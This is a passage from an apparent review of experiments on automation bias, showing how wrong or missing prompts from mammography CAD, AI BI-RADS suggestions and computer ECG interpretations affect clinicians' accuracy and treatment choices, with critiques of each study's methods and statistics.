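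These losses are much smaller than the gap in the follow-up experiment, but they are better evidence that missing prompts do harm. The same readers judged the same signs in both conditions, and their performance improved where CAD had placed a correct prompt and worsened where it had not. A general shift towards caution would have lowered performance in both cases.

The forms also show early signs of commission errors. When CAD prompted a harmless area, readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark it and 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. All these areas were on mammograms of women who had cancer, so the figures don't show how often false prompts would lead readers to recall healthy women.

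### Visible cancers that CAD left unmarked

Stephen Taplin and colleagues found a larger loss than this in an experiment at Group Health, a health system based in Seattle. Each reader again worked both with and without CAD. Earlier studies of CAD had selected cancers that were visible on the mammogram, but this one took a random sample from a screened population, according to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006). The sample came from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998.

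Nineteen radiologists each read 341 of these mammograms twice, in sessions six months apart. About a third came from women who remained free of cancer for two years, a third from women who developed it within one year and a third from women who developed it in the second year. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that, of the cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists overall identified 63.2% without CAD and 62.0% with it, which was not a meaningful change.

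For visible lesions that CAD had marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it, but for those it had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. The radiologists therefore identified about a fifth fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used CAD. The difference between marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant, and a similar pattern appeared for cancers diagnosed in the second year.

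Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to CAD over their own interpretation, and said "it is hard to ignore the technology". The researchers recommended training readers to look for the kinds of lesion CAD tends to miss, such as masses and areas where the breast tissue looks distorted.

But CAD also raised specificity from 72% to 75%, which would mean 30 fewer unnecessary recalls for every 1,000 cancer-free women screened. If the small drop in overall sensitivity were real, and about 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, CAD would add one missed cancer for about every 16,000 women screened. On those averages CAD looks worthwhile, but women whose cancers it fails to mark are worse off.

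### Experiments in which readers recalled more women or ignored CAD

CAD can also make readers more willing to recall. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms of 31 women who later developed interval cancers, mixed with 89 negative cases. With CAD, they recalled 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used CAD.

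With CAD, the odds of recall rose by about half both for women with cancer and for women without it. CAD therefore made the radiologists more likely to recall women, with little sign that it helped them tell cancers from normal cases. The software placed false prompts on 82% of the negative cases.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014) provide the strongest evidence that readers pay little attention to CAD, in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*. They tested two commercial CAD systems, one with 14 radiologists and the other with 15. Each group read 300 digital mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. It rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each system, and neither increase was statistically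 significant.

Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that CAD prompts rarely changed readers' cancer ratings, which stayed the same in 97.6% of cases with one system and 98% with the other. With the first system, the average radiologist recalled 51% of the cancers after seeing the prompts, while the software had detected 75%. At least 24% of the cancers must therefore have been ones that the software found and the radiologist still did not recall. Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly with CAD, but the researchers found no correlation between improvement and less experience of mammography.

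These findings do not directly contradict the British and Seattle results, because the reading procedure was different. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, radiologists recorded an opinion on each case, then looked at the CAD output and gave a second opinion. Comparing the two opinions shows whether prompts, or their absence, change an opinion already recorded, and they seldom did. It cannot show whether readers search less thoroughly because they know CAD will follow, since that would lower their performance in both readings. The British and Seattle experiments compared separate sessions with and without CAD, so a less thorough search would have shown up in their results.

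## Experiments with AI suggestions on mammograms

Unlike CAD, newer software may give an opinion on the whole mammogram, which a reader can simply adopt. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment on how radiologists respond when such an opinion is wrong.

### Wrong BI-RADS categories from a simulated AI

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category. For every mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI system. The system was a simulation, so the researchers could control how often it was wrong. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

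The researchers compared radiologists at three levels of experience. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the averages as 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
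| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists gave the right category to an average of two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the very experienced to five or six. Thomas Dratsch was surprised that the system's errors affected even highly experienced radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience did protect readers when the suggested category was too high. The researchers' measure of bias towards such suggestions averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

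The gaps in the table are larger than the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones took away 20. The gap is 60 points either way, and it would also include any difference in difficulty between the two groups of mammograms.

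An unaided score below 50% is quite possible, because choosing the exact category is hard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents matched the experts' category in only 46.6% of unaided readings. If the inexperienced group had also started at 46.6%, wrong advice would have lowered their score by about 27 points and right advice would have raised it by about 33. This is a rough guide at best, since the Romanian residents had at most a year's experience of breast imaging and read different cases.

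All wrong categories also count equally in the percentages. Rating a category 1 mammogram (nothing to report) as category 2 (a benign finding) changes little for the woman, but rating a category 4 mammogram as category 2 could mean that she does not get a biopsy.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that it shows how often such advice misleads them in screening. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of the effect Dratsch and colleagues measured may therefore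 be deference to advice in general.

### Advice that was wrong by one category

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment that did include an unaided reading. Radiologist Filippo Pesapane led the experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first unaided, then with an AI's suggested categories, and finally with the suggestions plus heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on. At least a month passed between sessions.

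Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted the AI's suggestion by one category for 30% of the mammograms, which made the advice wrong but not obviously so. In half of the resulting decisions, the radiologists saw the suggestion before forming an opinion, and in the other half they gave an opinion first.

The radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%) when it came first, and changed a correct opinion to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. The second figure is better evidence of harm because some of the 65 decisions may have matched the wrong suggestion by coincidence. Readers often differ by one category even without computer advice. For instance, the Romanian residents' unaided ratings were one category away from the experts' in 42% of readings.

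These radiologists changed their ratings far more often than those Cole and colleagues tested with CAD, who kept their original rating in about 98% of cases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cole and colleagues counted every case, including the many in which the reader and the software agreed, while the Milan figure covers only cases in which the researchers had made the advice wrong. A suggested category can also directly contradict a reader's rating, which a CAD prompt can't.

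With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often, in 17.8% of decisions when the suggestion came first and 17.2% when it came second. But they saw the heatmaps only in the last session, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may account for some of the improvement. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, their accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

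The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that came first (25 decisions), and the most experienced followed 30.0% (18 decisions). The German results differ in the same direction, but each group here had only two radiologists, so the size of the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers say the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that its influence can be reduced, but they warn against using it to estimate how often wrong advice sways radiologists in screening.

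### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real errors made by a commercial product. Ten readers from England's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with software from Lunit, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and displayed a prompt wherever the score was 10 or more.

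The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed prompts on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. A typical reader therefore recalled about ten of these 14 women unaided and five or six with the software.

This loss is much larger than the seven points that Taplin's group found in Seattle for visible cancers that CAD had left unmarked. One reason may be that the English readers could find most of the AI's missed cancers unaided, at least in this selected set, so they had more correct detections for wrong advice to undo. The Seattle radiologists had recalled only 37.4% of the unmarked cancers unaided, so they were already missing most of the cancers that the software missed.

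The comparison is also stronger than the one in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, where different people read with and without CAD. Its weakness is that everyone read unaided first, so any general drift towards recalling fewer women would look like an effect of the software. The researchers could have ruled this out with a second unaided reading or a random order.

In the model of gains and losses, if software missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of about 3.6 points on the others would offset the 32-point fall on the cancers it missed.

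The loss on missed cancers could be larger in practice than in the experiment, for several reasons. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, which might have led readers to distrust it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had limited experience with AI. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warned in an accompanying editorial that people used to a system performing well might not notice if it got worse after a software update.

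Two-thirds of these mammograms showed cancer, a much higher share than in screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor commenting on a different AI experiment in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), noted that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Screening readers expect nearly every mammogram to be normal, so they may accept a missing prompt even more easily.

### Why false prompts seemed to do less harm

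On the 14 normal mammograms with false prompts, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. Hall concludes that readers handled false prompts well. Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts.

But a specificity of 39% means that readers still wrongly recalled 61% of these healthy women. They had recalled 79% unaided, which left plenty of room for improvement, so people as well as the software mistook these normal mammograms for suspicious ones.

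The two results look less contradictory when expressed as changes in recall rate. With the software, readers recalled fewer women in both groups. The rate fell by 32 percentage points among women whose cancers the software had missed and by 18 points among healthy women with false prompts. A general shift towards recalling fewer women, whether from the software or the second reading, would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity.

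The scores could have produced such a shift, because a low score may reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the software, but only two did so with it. The researchers counted the software's output as a false alarm because prompts appeared. A reader could just as well have taken the low scores to mean that there was little to worry about, which was correct.

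False prompts are also easier to correct than missing ones. A false prompt marks a particular spot, where a harmless explanation may be obvious, but a reader can only correct a missing prompt by finding the cancer unaided. An experiment in Strasbourg gives some support to this explanation. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to review marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%), counting each breast separately.

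That difference is modest, and the number of missed cancers is small. The radiologists dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The Strasbourg radiologists were also more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists rejected its false alarms. They corrected 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and 13.6% when they did not. Radiologists in a Stockholm screening trial were similarly sceptical, recalling 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, according to DOTmed.

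Readers can therefore be sceptical of an AI's prompts and still be too easily reassured when it shows none. Showing more prompts would not be a simple solution, because false prompts still take up time. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Did readers stop looking?

Taib and colleagues suggest that the readers missed more cancers because they searched less. Their eye tracker recorded fixations, the pauses when the eye rests on one spot. For the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it.

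Fixations also became slightly shorter on normal mammograms with false prompts, averaging 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' conference abstract reports the change for this group, and the passage that Hall quotes from the full paper describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. AuntMinnie incorrectly attributes the change to the cancers that the AI missed.

In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane says the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the loss of sensitivity. The changes seem too small to support that. Over a 30-second reading, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 13 fixations instead of 14. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations but recalled 45% fewer of the cancers.

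A small average change could still matter if the lost fixation would have landed on the cancer, which whole-image averages can't show. Telling reduced search from a change of judgement would require knowing how long each reader looked at each cancer that they recalled unaided but missed with the software.

The gaze data count against the explanation that readers simply became quicker or lazier on a second viewing, because that should have changed their gaze on all kinds of mammogram. Taib and colleagues found changes only where the AI was wrong, although their study had just six normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked.

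Radiologists can also read mammograms better while searching less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions as they read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Half of the women had cancer.

With the AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time hardly changed. The radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with the AI, down from 11.1% without it. The time they spent looking at the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

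Coverage therefore fell by about 14%, a larger relative change than in Taib and colleagues' fixation rate, yet the radiologists read more accurately. Looking at less of the breast does no harm if the software directs attention to the right part. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted them to look more carefully.

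The two experiments are compatible because Gommers and colleagues report averages over all 75 cancers. If their AI had missed a tenth of the cancers and the radiologists had lost 32 points on those, a gain of just under 10 points on the rest would still have produced the overall improvement. Gommers and colleagues argue that the risk of erroneous advice is relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists. That is a good reason to expect a benefit on average, but women whose cancers the AI misses could still be harmed.

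### Residents' categories, confidence and choice of management

Trainees can gain more from a second opinion than experienced readers can, but they are less able to check it. Cîrlig and colleagues had ten residents read 112 examinations unaided and again four weeks later with a commercial AI. In the second session, the residents also saw their own earlier ratings. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the results give an idea of how often a real product changes a trainee's mind.

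The residents changed their category rating in 216 of 2,230 readings of single breasts (9.7%), usually toward the AI's output. When the AI reported no findings, they lowered 67 ratings and raised 12, and when it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the rating closer to the experts' and 80 took it further away. Some of these changes may have happened without the AI, but the study had no group that read the cases twice without it to check this.

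The residents changed their confidence more often than the category they assigned. Their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in only 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their own initial judgement. That trust was not always well placed, since the AI analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional images, while the residents also had tomosynthesis.

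The AI influenced the residents most when they were unsure. They changed the category in 23.3% of the readings where their initial confidence was lowest and in 3.6% of those where it was highest. A second opinion is most useful in doubtful cases, but readers are also most likely to accept a wrong one then.

A wrong opinion can affect the next step even when the trainee has classified the lesion correctly. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* with 20 residents in Ankara, ten early in their training and ten more advanced. The residents read descriptions of 15 fictional cases, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a statement interpreting it.

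Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, assigned at random. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a course of action: annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

With wrong estimates, the share of correct management choices fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the decline in correct management choices was among the early-stage residents, whose share fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For malignant cases, they chose the correct management 23 times out of 25 with a suitable estimate and 12 times out of 25 with a wrong one. The advanced residents' share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

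When the AI gave residents a wrong estimate but they still chose the correct category, 19.4% of their management choices (about 18 of 93) followed the AI's error. A resident could recognise a lesion as probably malignant and still not recommend a biopsy.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees give up their independence more readily when choosing management than when classifying a lesion. As evidence, they report that trainees chose correct management with a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. This cannot be right, because their own totals for wrong estimates show 101 correct management choices and only 93 correct categories. Correct management with a wrong category must therefore have been more common than a correct category with wrong management. Their conclusion is better supported by the larger fall in correct management, about 17 points compared with 11 for categories,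 but the difference is only nine decisions out of 150.

As in the German experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the falls reflect both the help from suitable estimates and the harm from wrong ones. The early-stage residents often followed the wrong estimates, though they rated their confidence in them at a median of only 3 out of 5. The median among the advanced residents was 1.

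## Experiments with wrong computer statements on ECGs

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) used 23 ECGs to test how often 30 internal medicine residents adopted errors in the computer's statements.

### False findings listed beside true ones

Each resident read ECGs both with and without the computer statements, in random order. Cardiologists had established the findings on each tracing. Reviewers who did not know whether a resident had seen a statement scored how many of those findings the resident had identified.

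Across all findings, accuracy rose from 48.9% without the computer statements to 55.4% with them, but the effect depended on whether the statement was right.

| What the researchers measured | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong finding | 34.6% | 67.7% |

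Correct computer statements raised residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Wrong statements lowered it by 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). But residents agreed with the wrong finding almost twice as often, and that increase was highly significant. It seems odd that this happened without a clear loss of accuracy.

The last column helps to explain it. With wrong statements, residents scored 48.3% for accuracy and 67.7% for agreement with the error, a total of 116%. The total could not have passed 100% if every answer had been either correct or a copy of the computer's mistake, so the two scores must count different things. An ECG often has several findings, and a resident can add a false one without dropping a true one. Suppose a tracing shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and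 the computer prints "old heart attack". A resident who writes down both still gets credit for the atrial fibrillation, but has also recorded a heart attack the patient never had.

Some residents would also have been wrong without the computer's advice and replaced their own mistake with the computer's. This raises agreement with the computer without changing accuracy.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a serious loss. The range of effects compatible with the results, calculated from the p-value, runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 19.

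Residents who had not seen the computer's false finding still made it themselves 34.6% of the time (see table). Doctors can misread the same tracings that a program misreads, so the wrong statements caused only about half of the residents' agreement with them.

### How accurate the software has to be

In the formula for weighing gain against loss, a gain of 15 points from correct statements and a loss of 8.4 points from wrong ones cancel out when the computer is right about 36% of the time (8.4 divided by 23.4). Only very poor software would be right less often, so on this measure residents do better with the statements than without them.

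The 36% break-even accuracy is uncertain, and would be about 56% if the true loss were 19 points. The calculation ignores the false findings that residents added to true ones. If accepting a false finding counted as heavily as missing a true one, the relevant loss would be the 33-point rise in agreement, and the break-even accuracy would be about 69%. It also treats all findings as equally important, although missing a heart attack matters far more than missing a minor conduction delay.

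It also leaves out findings for which the computer gave no statement. The residents' overall unaided accuracy of 48.9% is lower than the unaided figure for either group in the table, so the total must include other findings, presumably these. Residents might make omission errors on them, which neither the 15 points nor the 8.4 would include.

### Treatment that changed while the reading stayed the same

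A false finding causes harm mostly through what the doctor does next. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) asked 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine for both a reading and a treatment plan.

The residents heard a brief case at teaching conferences, and each took a handout with an ECG from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer statement that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a shortage of blood reaching the heart muscle. The others had no statement.

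The false statement made no significant difference to how residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked coronary artery, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% recommended revascularization if the computer had also reported ischemia, compared with 25% if there was no computer statement.

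The likely explanation is that a reading records a doctor's diagnosis but not how sure the doctor is. Suppose two residents both write "ischemia" and are each 60% sure. One has no computer statement and orders more tests. The other sees the same diagnosis in the computer statement, becomes 85% sure and sends the patient for a procedure. A researcher who compared only their readings would find no effect of the computer.

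The second resident's extra confidence is hard to justify, because the same tracing may have misled both the computer and the doctor.

Similarly, wrong risk estimates changed how the Ankara residents managed fictional mammography cases more than they changed the BI-RADS categories the residents assigned. In both experiments, a resident could make a commission error in treatment that would not appear in a reading score. The residents in Tsai and colleagues' experiment only read ECGs, so the 36% break-even point does not account for such treatment errors.

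Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Another tracing might have produced a bigger effect, or none. The comparison among residents who had read the ECG as showing ischemia only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and with 105 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the readings. A resident at a conference has less reason to be cautious than one with a patient, and in a hospital a cardiologist would usually have to agree before the procedure went ahead. The result is better evidence of how a false statement can do harm than of how many unnecessary procedures such statements cause.

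### Nine thousand readings in Brno

The largest experiment with deliberately wrong statements took place at the University Hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) recruited 30 fellows (doctors in specialist training) for *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*. The fellows were on average in their third year after qualifying. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other fields such as oncology and gastroenterology. All of them regularly worked in the emergency department, where they had to read ECGs.

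Each fellow read the same 100 tracings three times, with four weeks between rounds, which gave 9,000 readings. In one round the tracings carried no diagnosis. In another, each had a single proposed diagnosis, and half of these were deliberately wrong. Half of the fellows began with the unaided round and half with the single proposals. All of them finished with a round in which each tracing had four proposed diagnoses, one of which was right.

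Two cardiologists graded the answers as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. The last grade covered errors that could leave an emergency untreated or lead to dangerous treatment for a condition the patient did not have. Of the 100 tracings, 23 showed life-threatening conditions.

When the single proposal was right, cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, cardiology fellows agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

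These rates are well below the 67.7% that Tsai and colleagues found, but the tasks differed. The Brno fellows had to either confirm each proposal or dismiss it and write their own diagnosis, which forced them to judge it. The residents in the earlier experiment could agree with a false finding and still list the true ones. In addition, half of the Brno proposals were wrong, so an attentive fellow had good reason to become suspicious.

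Novotny and colleagues do not report how often fellows made the same wrong diagnoses without seeing the computer's proposals. If the fellows did so as often as the residents in the 2003 study, much of their agreement with wrong proposals would have little to do with automation bias.

Although half of the proposals were wrong, the fellows were more accurate overall with a single proposal than without one. The answer format may have exaggerated that benefit. A fellow who confirmed a complete and correct proposal got full marks, while one who wrote the same diagnosis unaided could be marked "almost correct" for leaving out a detail.

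### What the falls of 43% and 59% measure

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018), a second analysis of the same 9,000 readings, reports that accuracy fell by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the computer's proposal was wrong. These figures are much more alarming than those from the first analysis, but the 2017 results make it very unlikely that they are falls from unaided accuracy.

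After adjusting for specialty, experience and confidence, Novotny and colleagues found that the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, 4.43 times as high with four proposals and 10.87 times as high with a correct proposal. An odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a difference in accuracy of at most about 8 percentage points, whatever the starting accuracy. It cannot correspond to a relative fall of 43%, which would require a ratio of at least 1.76.

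The figures do agree if the baseline is accuracy with a correct proposal. If fellows were right 50% of the time unaided, the odds ratios imply an accuracy of about 42% with a wrong proposal and 89% with a correct one. The 89% is close to the rate at which fellows accepted correct proposals. The fall from 89% to 42% is 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms, which is within the range that Bond and colleagues report whether their percentages are absolute or relative.

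By this estimate, about 39 of the 47 points come from help the fellows did not get, and only 8 come from harm done by the wrong proposal. The German experiment with simulated BI-RADS suggestions also combined these two effects.

Tsai and colleagues also found a loss of about 8 points, and the loss in Brno was statistically significant. The match is partly luck, given how uncertain the earlier figure is and how differently the researchers scored the answers. Still, in both experiments doctors accepted wrong diagnoses much more often than those diagnoses kept them from giving a correct answer.

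Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert doctors more. The larger fall in accuracy among non-cardiology fellows is weak support for that. The two groups were equally accurate with correct proposals, but the cardiology fellows were more accurate without them. Fellows who know less about ECGs gain more from a correct proposal, so their accuracy drops more when it is missing, even if wrong proposals mislead both groups equally.

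The fellows' own doubts offered limited protection against wrong computer proposals. On a scale of 1 to 10, cardiology fellows who reached the right diagnosis rated their confidence at 8.40 on average after a correct proposal and 7.76 after a wrong one. Non-cardiology fellows who were right averaged 7.47 and 7.05. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in every round, with correlations no higher than 0.23 (1 would be a perfect match). Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others when their reading was dangerously wrong.

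Bond and colleagues tried to use the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty to predict whether each reading was correct. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital could not rely on such a model to identify readings in which a computer had misled the doctor.

### Four diagnoses instead of one

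The fellows did better with four proposals than with none, and better than they did overall in the single-proposal round. Novotny and colleagues suggest that several proposals prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion, and encourage more deliberate reasoning. They recommend that ECG machines offer more than one diagnosis, perhaps with a likelihood score for each. Researchers have since tested a similar idea, the certainty index.

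The experiment gives little support for this, because one of the four proposals was always right. A fellow could reach the correct answer by eliminating the three wrong ones, and a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. Real software sometimes does not propose the right diagnosis. The round also came last, when the fellows were seeing each tracing for the third time. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but point out that the fellows received no feedback between rounds and had four weeks to forget the tracings.

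The comparison with single proposals is also unfair because half of the single proposals were wrong, which lowered the average accuracy for that round. If unaided accuracy is again 50%, the odds ratios imply about 76% accuracy with four proposals. Single proposals would match that if about 73% of them were right, and would do better if more were right. For common diagnoses that programs usually get right, showing four possibilities could therefore make doctors less accurate than showing one. A fair test would put the rounds in random order and include some tracings for which all four proposals were wrong.

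### Studies in which the statements mostly helped

Researchers who use the ordinary output of ECG software, without adding errors, tend to find a benefit or no clear effect. Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of computer-assisted test interpretation on physician decision making*, found that 22 cardiologists read ECGs about 28% faster and agreed more often with an expert standard when they had the computer's interpretation.

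Junior emergency doctors gained less from computer reports. In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) gave ten of them 50 ECGs each, half with a computer report. The doctors made major errors in 22.4% of readings without the report and 18.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

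The computer made major errors on only two of the 50 tracings, or 4%. Doctors who had its report made major errors more than four times as often, mainly because they did not use good advice. Since only two reports were seriously wrong, only about ten of the 250 aided readings could test whether bad advice misled doctors.

Teaching may contribute to this neglect, since many of the doctors Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed had learned to ignore the printout. Doctors who ignore it avoid the computer's errors but also lose its help, which is more useful to those who know less about ECGs.

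A much larger study, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), found a clear benefit from the computer's report. In it, 892 people read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical description, and then read the same 30 again in a different order with the computer's report. The participants included 259 residents, 137 medical students, 123 cardiology fellows and 82 nurses.

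Accuracy rose by 15.1% with the report, and the average time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Accuracy improved in every professional group, most among medical students (19.9%) and least among cardiology fellows (10.9%). Self-rated confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Some of the improvement must come from practice, because everyone saw the reports on their second pass through the same tracings. Practice probably matters most for the time saved, since people read a familiar ECG faster. Kashou and colleagues could have measured the practice effect by giving some participants a second round without reports.

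These gains do not contradict the experiments with wrong statements. If a computer is right 90% of the time, the gain and loss that Tsai and colleagues measured would give residents a net improvement of about 12.7 points. Kashou and colleagues report a 14.4% improvement for residents. As with CAD, such an average shows little about what happens when the computer is wrong.

### Advice presented as coming from AI

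Newer experiments replace the familiar printout with advice that doctors believe comes from AI. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) gave 20 ECGs to 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena. A simulated AI proposed a diagnosis for each tracing and then gave a written explanation. The diagnosis was right for 70% of the tracings. The researchers made sure the first five were correct so that early mistakes would not make readers distrust the AI. A cardiologist had secretly written the explanations, and 40% of them were wrong or not quite relevant.

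The residents trusted AI more at the end of the experiment than at the start, while the specialists' trust did not change significantly. The residents' increased trust was not necessarily a mistake, because the simulated AI was right more often than the average reader and many of them could benefit from its advice.

The explanations are more worrying, because readers who rated them highly changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output. Yet readers did not rate correct explanations significantly higher than wrong ones. A plausible explanation could therefore persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, a danger that Cabitza and colleagues call the white-box paradox. Their evidence for it is incomplete, because the link between high ratings and changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one was not statistically significant, though it was only a little weaker than the link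 with changes for the better.

*Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Kutter and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting advice at the University Hospital in Würzburg. Twenty-three physicians diagnosed three ECGs with no help, three with the relevant parts of the tracing marked and three with a written diagnosis. The researchers told the physicians that the algorithm was very good but not perfect, although its advice was always right.

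The physicians scored 56% on their own, 66% with the marks and 80% with the written diagnosis. Only the difference between no help and the written diagnosis was statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that the marks raised the share of time physicians spent looking at the relevant segments from 31% to 50%, but looking longer was not associated with better diagnosis. Many physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore.

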